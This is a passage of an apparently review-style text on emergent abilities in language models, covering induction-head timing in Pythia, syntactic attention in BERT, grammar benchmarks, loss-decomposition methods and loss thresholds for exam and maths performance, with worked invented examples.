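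Baherwani and colleagues found large differences between Pythia runs with the same settings, which is odd if settings determine the timing. Much of this conflict probably arises because the studies count different things as copying. Howe's measure averages over random sequences and detects the general mechanism. A model can fail a single prompt long after that mechanism has formed, because other parts of the model may make a different token more likely. Baherwani and colleagues found that even within one run, the model began to succeed on different copying prompts at different times. They also trained some 160-million-parameter models for 5,000 steps on a different dataset. These models learned to complete the repeated word, but none passed the 1-to-9 test, perhaps because the data was different.

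The ten-seed Pythia runs come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), whose results show the same contrast. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was consistent across seeds, but models trained with different seeds often gave different answers to the same question. Their agreement settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Seeds also affect which heads do the copying. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) reports three runs from ordinary starting weights that formed induction heads in 12 different places, with no overlap between any two runs. Models that differ this much internally could easily have similar average results but different results on a particular prompt.

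Coarse checkpoints also hide some variation. Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so a run that jumped at step 550 would look the same as one that jumped at step 950. The slowest of Howe's 30 runs took 1.31 times as long as the fastest, a spread small enough to fit inside that gap. The matching times in the five Pythia models therefore rule out large seed effects on the general mechanism better than small ones, and even for large effects the evidence is limited because Howe had only one run for each model.

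The advantage of larger models may also depend on the test. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues found in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) that most Pythia models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, whatever their size. On the test with John and Mary, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 billion and 12 billion were about as slow as the 160-million-parameter model. Baherwani and colleagues compared only models up to 410 million parameters, a range in which extra size may help most.

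The most likely way to reconcile these results is that training settings determine roughly when the general mechanism forms, the seed shifts that time a little, and the seed and model size have much larger effects on when a particular prompt succeeds. Running Howe's test on all ten seeds of each Pythia model would check the second part.

### How sudden the jump is

Steps 512 and 1,000 look close together on a logarithmic time axis, but almost half of the first 1,000 training steps fall between them, so a fairly gradual change could fit in the gap. Finer measurements make this less likely. Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 checkpoints during the first billion tokens of each run, and in the run they show in detail, every measure of copying still changed abruptly. Accuracy rose slightly later than the other measures, as expected, because it stays at zero until the correct token ranks first. For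 the later jumps on single prompts, a gap of 1,000 steps is less than 1% of training, so the rise is short compared with the training before it.

Testing single prompts has the opposite risk, because it can show a leap even if the average over many prompts rises smoothly. In the 410-million-parameter models, Baherwani and colleagues found that different copying prompts relied on many of the same heads, with nearly five times the overlap expected by chance. That suggests a shared mechanism, but in one of the seven runs they checked, the overlap was barely above chance. Howe's results are more reassuring, because the leap appears in an average over random sequences.

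The probability of the correct token is a continuous score, but it can appear to jump even when log probability rises steadily, because it is the exponential of log probability. If log probability goes from −8.1 to −6.1, −4.1, −2.1 and −0.1 over five checkpoints, the probability goes from 0.0003 to 0.002, 0.017, 0.12 and 0.90. Each step is 2 nats, yet a plot of the probability would show a long plateau and then a spike. Baherwani and colleagues also present this score as ruling out a metric-induced jump, but the steep rises on single prompts may be partly metric-induced. Plotting them in nats would show how much.

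This objection does not apply to the main jump in copying, which Howe and Olsson and colleagues measured in nats. That jump is the best-supported case of learning dynamics causing an abrupt gain in language models. It appears in the training loss, it shifts when researchers change the architecture, and it has a known mechanism, each part of which the model learns smoothly when the other parts are supplied. It is also fairly predictable. The evidence that skills arrive at random times comes mostly from single prompts, and reflects when a model applies copying to a particular text more than when it learns to copy.

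## Grammar and carrying, learned within a single training run

Copying affects so much text that the average loss curve shows a bump when a model learns it. Most skills affect far fewer tokens, so researchers have to examine more than a seemingly smooth loss curve to find out whether a model learns them abruptly. They have done this for grammar and for carrying digits in addition.

### Attention to grammatical neighbours in BERT

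BERT, an early language model from Google, learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained it with three random seeds and tracked its attention patterns and grasp of grammar during training.

An adjective depends on its noun, and an object depends on its verb. Some of BERT's attention heads each specialise in one such relation. To measure what they call syntactic attention, the researchers chose the head that best picked out the related word for each relation, then counted how often the chosen heads were right on 1,000 newspaper documents.

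They tested grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair differ slightly, and only one is grammatical, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

In every run, the loss dropped steeply between about step 20,000 and step 30,000. Syntactic attention rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply afterwards, while the loss was still falling.

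The optimizer could have produced this pattern by taking larger steps during that period. But the jumps remained when the researchers plotted them against the distance the weights had moved instead of the number of steps. The jump in grammar also remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the grammatical sentence's share of the pair's combined probability. That check is weaker than it looks, because this share, like the token probabilities in the copying tests, can jump even when log probabilities change steadily. The drop in the loss doesn't have this problem.

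Among 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their seeds, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between syntactic attention and BLiMP accuracy. To test for a causal link, they changed the training objective:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one encourages it. The table shows averages over three seeds.

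| Syntactic attention | Loss, step 100,000 | BLiMP, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | BLiMP, step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Constant suppression removed both jumps and lowered the grammar score. It also raised the loss, but a worse model overall probably doesn't alone explain the lower grammar score, because the models with encouraged attention had even higher loss and their grammar was as good as ordinary BERT's. When the researchers shifted the jump in attention to other times, the jump in grammar still came after it.

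The evidence supports the claim that handling complex grammar depends partly on syntactic attention, which is weaker than their conclusion that such attention is necessary. The models with suppressed syntactic attention still did better than guessing, and their deficit is a little under two standard errors at both checkpoints.

Briefly suppressing syntactic attention made the jump in attention earlier and larger. Longer suppression delayed and weakened the jump, and if it lasted long enough, the jump did not happen even after the suppression ended. At around step 6,000, the suppressed models began to rely more on distant words, a strategy that seems to compete with syntactic attention. The researchers add that other architectures or optimizer settings might remove the abruptness.

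### How a smooth curve can hide jumps

The suppressed models also show how jumps can disappear from the loss. Chen and colleagues tested how well they filled a gap in passages of different lengths. Performance rose sharply on the longest passages first, then on shorter and shorter ones, while the overall loss fell gradually. In ordinary BERT, the gains at all lengths came at about the same time, and the loss visibly dropped. (Its checkpoints were too far apart to show whether the gains were exactly simultaneous.)

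The jumps on the parity subtasks averaged out in a similar way. For a small invented example, suppose five skills matter equally, and the loss on each falls along the same sigmoid at a different time:

loss on a skill = 1 / (1 + exp(2·(t − m)))

The midpoints m are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

| Time | Loss on skill 1 | Loss on skill 3 | Loss on skill 5 | Average over all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
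| 2 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Each skill makes most of its progress in two units of time, yet the average loss falls in almost a straight line. Five skills that all improved steadily from start to finish would give nearly the same average, so researchers can't tell from a smooth loss curve whether it hides jumps and have to measure the skills separately.

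### Five kinds of grammar in small models

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) did this for grammar in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps on about 200 million tokens, and tested them on BLiMP every 100 steps.

They tested whether models first succeed on phrases that appeared in their training text. For each sentence pair, they checked whether the deciding phrase, such as "this sketch" or "this sketches", had appeared there word for word. On five kinds of grammar, accuracy on pairs with familiar phrases reached 80% between 100 and 900 steps earlier than accuracy on the rest. Randomly splitting the pairs into groups of the same sizes rarely produced such long delays. On pairs with unfamiliar phrases, accuracy typically reached 80% at step 600 for one form of subject–verb agreement, at step 700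 for agreement between determiner and noun, and at step 1,100 for sentences such as "There is soon to be a cat existing".

The researchers also measured a continuous score, the log-probability margin:

margin = log P(grammatical sentence) − log P(ungrammatical sentence)

The table gives the average margin for three of the five kinds, with accuracy in brackets.

| Step | Determiner and noun | Subject and verb | "There is soon to be" | Training loss |
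|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −2.34 (17%) | −0.26 (51%) | +1.73 (64%) | 6.78 |
| 300 | −1.61 (28%) | +0.21 (57%) | +0.99 (52%) | 6.12 |
| 400 | −0.82 (44%) | +0.60 (64%) | +1.21 (54%) | 5.59 |
| 500 | +0.23 (70%) | +1.16 (70%) | +1.65 (60%) | 5.44 |
| 600 | +0.57 (72%) | +1.89 (82%) | +1.77 (60%) | 4.91 |
| 2,000 | +3.12 (90%) | +2.63 (90%) | +4.03 (82%) | 4.00 |

While the training loss falls smoothly, margins and accuracy mostly rise over the same interval, which differs between kinds of grammar. Muckatira and colleagues take this as a sign that the transitions are not an effect of the scoring. The margins show that the models really improved, but they don't show a jump.

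On determiners and nouns, accuracy rose from 17% to 70% in 300 steps, which was 73% of its total gain after step 200. In those steps the margin rose by 0.7 to 1.1 nats every 100 steps and made only 47% of its gain. By step 600, the margin had made 53% of its gain for determiners and nouns and 74% for subjects and verbs, while the training loss had completed 67% of its fall. So these margins rose about as gradually as the loss fell, and the pass mark made the change in accuracy look sharper. The "there is" sentences are harder to judge because nearly all of their gain came after step 600, and the only margins published for that period are from the last checkpoint.

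These five kinds of grammar are also not typical of BLiMP. The researchers needed a transition they could observe, so they excluded 19 of the 67 sets because the models learned them too early and 27 because accuracy never reached 80%. Further criteria removed most of the rest. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) charts all 67 sets for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. Accuracy stayed well below chance on some sets, and on one it rose early and then declined. *CxMP* (2026) examined larger models and found that OLMo 2 learned to recognise grammatical sentences relatively early but took longer to learn what particular constructions mean. Grammar therefore consists of many skills with different learning curves, so a sudden rise in one is little evidence of how the others develop.

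As in BERT, attention changed when grammar improved. The largest increases were in a few heads, and these heads differed between kinds of grammar. But Muckatira and colleagues did not suppress or supply these attention patterns, so their results don't show whether the change in attention caused the improvement.

### Splitting the loss twice

Both grammar studies began with a skill the researchers had chosen. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, instead looked for skills in the loss. They recorded a separate loss curve for each token and used a clustering algorithm to group tokens whose curves had similar shapes, because tokens that improve at the same time may depend on the same skill.

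A token can depend on more than one skill, however. In 347 + 128, the tens digit requires adding 4 and 2, and also carrying a 1 from 7 + 8. To separate such skills, the researchers split each token's loss again, by direction in weight space. A network's weights can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and each training step moves that point. For a small step,

change in loss ≈ sum over directions of (slope of the loss along the direction × distance moved along it)

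Suppose the loss on a digit falls by 2 per unit of movement in direction A and rises by 1 per unit in direction B. A step that moves the weights 0.1 units along A and 0.05 along B changes the loss by −0.2 + 0.05 = −0.15. The POLCA method adds a correction for curvature and sums each direction's contributions over training. This gives each token one curve per direction, and it clusters the curves for each direction separately.

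There are as many independent directions as weights, so the researchers had to select some. At regular intervals during training, they added the direction in which the loss curved most sharply. They then discarded any direction along which the average loss rose over the run.

They first tested the method on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Plain loss curves largely separated the digits by position, because the model learned the positions at different times, but the curves did not separate digits that needed a carry from digits that did not.

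| What the researchers clustered | Highest share of carry digits in a cluster | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss along the selected directions | 97% | 36% |
| Loss along random directions | 90% | 3% |
| Loss along directions selected with the checkpoints shuffled | 86% | 30% |

Nearly half of all tens and hundreds digits involve a carry when the digits are random, so a share of 51% means almost no separation. The best cluster from the selected directions consisted almost entirely of carry digits and contained about three quarters of all such digits. "Late" here means after step 1,000, when the average loss had flattened.

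The researchers then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and analysed 12,600 tokens. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after a sentence's opening clause. Another contained phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "my brother, a doctor". Along the same direction, the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list, moved the opposite way. Clustering the plain loss found little beyond the later tokens of multi-token nouns, and it showed breakthroughs only very early in training.

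The English results are harder to check than the arithmetic ones, where the researchers knew which digits needed a carry. They labelled the English clusters partly by hand, after looking at typical members of each. The automatic part of the labelling used only parts of speech, so it would miss skills that depend on meaning.

### Choosing a direction in hindsight

Kangaslahti and colleagues took their directions from the same training run in which they then looked for breakthroughs. An older result shows why that is risky. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that moves at random through a space with thousands of dimensions. They waited until the walk was over and found the direction in which the path had varied most. Over a walk of n steps, the position along that direction follows

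position ∝ cos(π·t/n)

This curve looks like a sigmoid, nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. It accounts for about 61% of the variation in the path, although nothing was learned. An S-shaped curve along a direction picked afterwards is therefore weak evidence of a burst of learning.

The random walk's S-curve is very gentle, though, taking 59% of the run to go from 10% to 90% of its change. Choosing a direction this way would not by itself produce a single drop that lasts a small part of training. POLCA also picks directions by curvature instead of variation, and plots loss instead of position. The random walk shows that directions chosen in hindsight can mislead, but not that they did here.

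The other two rows of the arithmetic table help answer the question. Random directions don't depend on the training run, yet they still produced a cluster with 90% carry digits, so the separation of carrying from other skills is not an artefact of how the directions were selected. The evidence for the late breakthroughs is weaker, because they almost vanished along random directions. They still appeared when the researchers shuffled the checkpoints, but those directions came from the same run. A stronger test would be to fix the directions early in training and check whether later breakthroughs appear along them.

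Kangaslahti and colleagues' definition of a breakthrough adds to the doubt. They place a breakthrough at the point where a curve accelerates most. Every curve, however gentle, has such a point, so the 36% figure shows when the curves bend but not how sharply.

A sharp drop in loss along one direction need not change what the model can do. If a token's loss falls by 1 nat through movement in one direction and rises by 1 nat through movement in another, the model predicts that token as well as it did before. In the addition model, the plain loss on the carry clusters was smoother than the loss along the selected directions. So POLCA found a distinct part of how the model learned to carry, but it did not show that the ability to carry appeared abruptly.

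### An output layer that is still learning

Accuracy, loss and log-probability margins all depend on the model's output layer, which is a further weakness. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the final hidden state. The output layer contains another list, called a row, for each token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies the hidden state by the token's row, number by number, and adds up the results. Training changes both the hidden states and the rows, so a better prediction can come from either.

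In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) combined hidden states from one Pythia checkpoint with the output layer from another to separate the effects of the two. One of their prompts is "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are". In the 1-billion-parameter model, the hidden state at step 1,000 makes "is" more likely than "are" with the output layer from the same step, but "are" more likely with the final output layer.

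Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 2), and subtracting the row for "is" from the row for "are" gives (1, −1) at step 1,000. The dot product of the hidden state and this difference is 1 − 2 = −1, so "is" scores higher. If the difference changes to (1, 1) by the end of training, the dot product becomes 1 + 2 = 3, and "are" scores higher with the same hidden state.

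On 320 similar prompts, applying the final output layer to the step-1,000 hidden states raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%. But accuracy fell to 57% when the researchers first rotated the final layer to match the early one as closely as possible. The gain therefore depends on the final layer's orientation, and by itself it is poor evidence that the early output layer was limiting the model's accuracy.

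A second experiment bypasses the output layer by training a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's hidden state to predict whether the subject is singular or plural. On the untrained model, the probe was right 45% of the time, about as good as guessing. At step 512 it was right 97% of the time, while the model still chose the right verb 50% of the time. By step 2,000 the model chose the right verb every time.

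So the hidden states contained the subject's number before the model's outputs reflected it. A slow output layer can't fully explain the delay, because no output layer from the other intermediate checkpoints did better than chance on the step-512 states either. The hidden states also had to change before an output layer could use them. A probe shows only that information is present, and for agreement the model must also connect the plural "keys" to its verb.

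To test whether the output layer affects timing, He and colleagues trained models with 31 million parameters and changed only that layer's learning rate. Raising the rate closed the gap between the probe and the outputs sooner. After 0.27 billion tokens, the loss was 1.2 nats lower with the rate quadrupled, but the final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. They ran each setting once, and the probe predicted how common the next token was instead of its grammar. Still, the experiment shows that changing the output layer's learning rate alone can make a model appear much more advanced early in training.

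In Pythia, the output layer reorganises most between about steps 512 and 1,600, overlapping the period when copying appears. The evidence for the jump in copying includes attention scores, which don't pass through the output layer. Measurements of syntactic attention in BERT also bypass the output layer, but BLiMP accuracy depends on it. Part of the delay between BERT's syntactic attention and its grammatical accuracy could therefore be due to later changes in the output layer, though nobody has measured this. Continuous scores have the same problem because they use the same outputs. To determine when a model learns a skill, researchers also need to measure its hidden states or attention.

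### Which of these skills jumped

BERT's syntactic attention is a convincing case of an abrupt gain caused by learning dynamics. The jump coincides with a drop in the loss, it recurs across seeds, and preventing it harms grammar more than a general decline in quality would explain. The grammar of the small 2026 models improved quickly, but mostly no more suddenly than their loss, and measuring it by accuracy exaggerated the change. The evidence on carrying shows a separate component of learning but doesn't demonstrate a jump in the skill. A smooth loss curve can hide abrupt learning, as the suppressed BERT models show, but these studies don't establish that it usually does.

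## Exams and word problems: do abilities appear at a fixed loss?

A smooth loss curve can hide abrupt learning, but the loss may still predict when an ability will appear. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, proposed that a model's abilities depend on its pretraining loss, regardless of its size or how long it was trained. They found that on exams and maths word problems, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. At that loss, the typical probability of the correct token is 11%.

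### Equal loss, equal scores

Du and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, the first two on 3 trillion tokens and the largest on 2.5 trillion. All three had the same tokenizer, the same mixture of English and Chinese training text, and nearly the same design. The researchers saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 benchmarks.

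| Task | English | Chinese | Scores began to rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | From the start |
| Choosing how an event continues | HellaSwag | ClozeT | From the start |
| Questions about a passage | RACE | C3 | From the start |
| Deciding what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | From the start |
| Multiple-choice exams | MMLU | C-Eval | At a loss of about 2.2 |
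| Maths word problems | GSM8K | GSM8K-Chinese | At a loss of about 2.2 |

On each benchmark, the checkpoints of all three models fell on one curve when the researchers plotted score against loss, but mostly did not when they plotted score against training compute. So a small model trained for a long time scored about as well as a large model trained for a short time when their losses were equal.

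Intermediate checkpoints are not quite like finished models, because developers lower the learning rate towards the end of a run and this reduces the loss. Du and colleagues therefore also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. Each had its own complete learning-rate schedule. The finished models also fell largely on common curves, but none of them rose clearly above guessing on the exams or word problems. The evidence that different models share a threshold therefore comes from only three runs, one at each size. (A later section describes retrained Qwen models, which help to show how much such results vary between runs.)

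The shared threshold across four benchmarks is also less of a coincidence than it seems, because they cover only two kinds of task. GSM8K-Chinese is a translation of GSM8K, and C-Eval is a Chinese exam much like MMLU.

Published results for two other model families gave similar curves, except that Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA scored lower than smaller models at the same loss during the first tenth of its training. Du and colleagues suspect that smoothing in the published plots caused this. They could not test the threshold on either family, because the largest Pythia model never scored above chance on MMLU or GSM8K and Meta had not published LLaMA's curves for those benchmarks. But the three new models showed turning points on three BIG-Bench tasks from the 2022 catalogue of emergent abilities.

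### The model size that a threshold implies

Du and colleagues use these results to redefine emergence. An ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If guessing counts as zero, performance is

f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here L is the pretraining loss, η is the loss threshold, and f rises as L falls. For a fixed number of training tokens, the loss of a model with N parameters follows the scaling law

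L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where N₀ and α are constants. The ability appears at the size where L(N) = η, so

(N₀/N)^α = η − L∞

N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Smaller models score zero and larger ones improve, as in the 2022 definition. If L∞ is above η, no model trained on that many tokens will gain the ability, however large it is.

For example, suppose L∞ is 1.7, α is 0.3, and a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.4. For the loss to reach a threshold of 2.2, its gap above L∞ must shrink from 0.7 to 0.5, which takes a model 1.4^(1/0.3) ≈ 3.1 times as large. If the threshold is 2.1, the model must be 6.5 times as large. A small error in the threshold therefore causes a large error in the predicted size.

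The formula also explains why abilities don't appear at a fixed model size. More training tokens lower the loss, so a smaller model can cross the threshold.

This definition doesn't require a jump, because f can rise slowly from zero. Du and colleagues write that performance on the exams and word problems "gradually climbs" once the loss is below 2.2. They found a bend in the curve, which need not be a jump.

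### Exams under continuous scores

Accuracy on a multiple-choice exam counts each answer as either right or wrong, so the flat stretch might hide steady progress. To check, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score.

The average probability of the correct option also began to improve only near the threshold. This is good evidence because the correct answers on both exams are spread evenly over the letters A to D. A model that ignores the question may strongly prefer one letter, but its average is still

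(p_A + p_B + p_C + p_D)/4 = 0.25

A model can therefore raise this average only if its probabilities depend on the question in a useful way.

The Brier score did improve before the threshold, which looks like the gradual progress we would expect if the choice of metric caused the jump. Du and colleagues reply that a falling Brier score doesn't necessarily indicate any skill. The table shows four models that each give the same probabilities to every question. The first and last examples come from Du and colleagues.

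| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Average Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.50 | 25% |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.02 | 25% |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.78 | 25% |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% |

A model that gives each of four answers a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of (1 − 0.25)² + 3 · 0.25² = 0.75. This is half the average score of a model that always puts all its probability on the same letter, if the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters. Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the guessing level, and their models did not beat it until the loss fell to the threshold.

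However, a model can have a Brier score above 0.75 and still have skill. For example, one that puts all its probability on one option and is right 40% of the time scores 1.2, although it does better than guessing. Here, the probability of the correct option stays flat, which rules this out, so the case for a real bend depends on having both scores.

Du and colleagues also apply this argument to the four BIG-Bench tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues had made jumps disappear by using the Brier score, where lower is better. They suspect, but have not confirmed, that the published scores had been divided by the number of options, because one score would otherwise be implausibly good for such a small model. Guessing would then score 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest model would have done better. If they are right, the smaller models' scores improved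 smoothly without the models getting better at the task, and one of the best pieces of evidence that the choice of metric causes the jumps is much weaker.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a similar pattern in the open model family OpenLLaMA. Scores on MMLU and the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA stayed flat and then improved, whether the researchers measured accuracy or a continuous score based on log probabilities.

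So the pass mark does not fully explain the exam results, but the question format might. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out that a model facing lettered options must find the right answer and then match it to its letter. A model that knew many answers but could not do the matching would stay at guessing level on all these scores. Two of Du and colleagues' results count against this as the whole explanation. RACE has a similar prompt format, yet scores on it rose from the start, and GSM8K has no options but a similar threshold. Du and colleagues think the exams and word problems bend late because they are harder. (The next section returns to multiple-choice scoring and the probability that models give to wrong options.)

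### Word problems without a continuous score

The same test was not run on GSM8K. The model writes out its working, but exact match credits only a correct final number, so errors can compound over the steps. This alone could produce an apparent threshold. As an invented example, suppose the loss on the whole correct answer is always ten times the amount by which pretraining loss exceeds 1.7.

| Pretraining loss | Loss on the answer | Exact match | Correct out of 1,319 |
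|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 7 | 0.09% | 1 |
| 2.2 | 5 | 0.7% | 9 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 5% | 66 |
| 1.8 | 1 | 37% | 485 |

On a plot, the GSM8K score would seem to rise above zero at a loss of about 2.2, and all models with equal loss would score the same, although the loss on the answer falls in a straight line. Even the nine correct answers in the second row would prove little. Snell and colleagues note that always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6%, or about 34 of the 1,319 test questions.

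*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) provides part of the missing test. The researchers measured how well models predicted the reference answers on a group of benchmarks that includes GSM8K, using bits per byte (the loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes). The results fell on a single curve when plotted against loss on general text, and the measure remained useful at model sizes where accuracy was close to zero. Models therefore get better at predicting the answers before they solve the problems.

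This evidence favours metric-induced emergence, but not decisively. A worked solution contains many ordinary words, such as "She has" or "so the total is", that a model can learn to predict without learning to calculate. To find out whether the skill improves smoothly, researchers would have to measure the loss only on the tokens that depend on the calculation.

### What a threshold explains

The theory of discrete skills that Michaud and colleagues tested on sparse parity predicts that models with equal loss have equal abilities. The removable loss after n skills is proportional to n^(−α), whatever stopped the model from learning more. With α = 0.4, a model learns the hundredth skill when the removable loss is 16% of its value after the first. A network limited by parameters reaches that loss with 100 times as many parameters as it needs for the first skill, and one limited by examples or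 training steps reaches it with about 630 times as many of those.

The argument requires all models to learn the skills in the same order, but it doesn't depend on how long each skill takes. In the Domino model of Liu and colleagues, for instance, the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of training steps. This affects when a model learns its hundredth skill, but not its loss at that point.

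Learning dynamics that added skills one by one would therefore produce common curves and fixed thresholds. The invented word-problem example also produces them, without any discrete skills. If the model's probability of a correct answer depends only on its loss, so does any score computed from that probability, with or without a pass mark. So the threshold shows the loss at which a score starts to rise but cannot show why it rises.

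Models may also learn something relevant while their loss is still above the threshold. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually learn useful internal features while their performance stays poor, and then suddenly master the task. If the same happens with exams, a model whose loss is just above the threshold could already have most of what it needs, and even the continuous scores wouldn't show it because they measure only the model's outputs.

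### How the threshold depends on the text

The value of 2.2 has no meaning outside Du and colleagues' models, partly because loss per token depends on how a tokenizer divides the text. Suppose a model's total loss on 1,000 bytes of text is 550 nats. The loss per token is 2.2 if the tokenizer divides the text into 250 tokens, but 2.75 if it divides the text into 200 longer tokens, though the model predicts the text equally well. The loss is 0.79 bits per byte in both cases.

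Even when progress is measured by loss, the training text affects when an ability appears. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differ only in their training data. They measured the loss of both on the same held-out web text so that the values were comparable. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the second version began to improve at a higher loss than the first. The theory of discrete skills would predict this, since different text contains each skill at a different frequency and models should therefore learn the skills in a different order.

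Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, examined more than 6,000 checkpoints to find out what else matters. They measured each model's loss on the correct answers to a range of tests and fitted

task loss = K · (general loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach on general text and on the task. Changing the pretraining data shifted this curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer mattered little once they used bits per byte, and model size, context length and optimizer settings mattered little or not at all. Even Mamba, which has a very different architecture from a transformer, stayed close to the transformers' curve.

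In one of their results, a Mamba model never beat guessing on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, but its loss on the correct answers followed the fitted curve as closely as it did on other tests. This need not contradict Du and colleagues' flat continuous scores on MMLU, because the two measures differ. Loss on the correct answer can fall because the model is getting better at predicting exam language in general, which also makes the wrong answers more probable. The MMLU scores compare the options, so they are closer to what the exam tests.

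More recent work supports the rule that equal loss means equal ability when the data is fixed. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared transformers that apply normalization (a rescaling of the signals inside the network) before each layer's main computation with others that apply it afterwards. On several easy tests, both architectures followed the same curve of accuracy against loss. They add that the curves stop matching if the data changes. But they chose tests on which very small models already do better than guessing, so their results do not show whether both architectures would start to beat guessing at the same loss on harder tests.

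### Two thresholds for one recall task

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis and colleagues, 2025) looked for loss thresholds in a much simpler setting. Its transformers read sequences of five-number vectors. Each sequence has its own hidden rule that turns each vector into the next. The training examples interleave pieces of several sequences and mark each piece with its sequence's label. When a label returns, the model must continue that sequence from where it stopped.

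They tested four model sizes. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn to resume a sequence, but all four began to predict the first vector after the label at a loss of about 0.065. In one version of the test, the smallest model's threshold for this vector was about 0.02 higher than the others'. The models began to predict the second vector earlier in training, at a loss of just over 0.1. These losses are squared errors, so they are not comparable with 2.2. The task was also scored by squared error, so the thresholds did not come from a pass mark.

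The two thresholds belong to different mechanisms. The model must use the label to predict the first vector, but for the second it can compare the vector it has just seen with the earlier sequences. When Daniels and colleagues reduced a trained model to the connections needed for each prediction, they found 200 for the first vector and 40 for the second, with none in common. When they swapped the returning label for that of another sequence, the error on the first vector rose sharply at the stage of training where it would normally have fallen. They have therefore identified what the model learns at the threshold in this case, which Du and colleagues did not do for exams. However, the models are tiny, and the one they studied most closely has 2.4 million parameters.

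A related experiment shows that a threshold can also depend on the prompt. Daniels and colleagues gave checkpoints of OLMo 2 (7 billion parameters) two example translations between English and Spanish, then a new sentence to translate. When the prompt labeled the languages "X" and "Y", the models could not reliably start the translation until about step 50,000, although they were better at continuing one. When the prompt named the languages, they could start much earlier. The "X" and "Y" prompt also tested whether the model could work out what the task was.

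### Forecasting the threshold by finetuning

If an ability appears at a certain loss, developers would like to know that loss before they train a model that reaches it. Snell and colleagues tried to forecast it using finetuning, which is further training on examples of the task. Finetuning makes the ability appear at a higher loss, and more finetuning data raises that loss further. At equal loss, the shift was the same for models of different sizes.

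They describe the score with a flat line that meets a sloping one:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the guessing level, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which the lines meet. They then assume that E depends on the number of finetuning examples, D:

E(D) = k · log(D)^m + C

They fit the constants to small models finetuned on different amounts of data, then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which models start to improve without finetuning. For instance, if k = 0.01, m = 2 and C = 1.8, with natural logarithms, the bend is at a loss of 2.49 for 4,000 examples, 2.28 for 1,000 and 2.13 for 300. With five examples in a prompt, it should be at 1.83. This is a long extrapolation, since the smallest useful finetuning sets often contained a few hundred examples.

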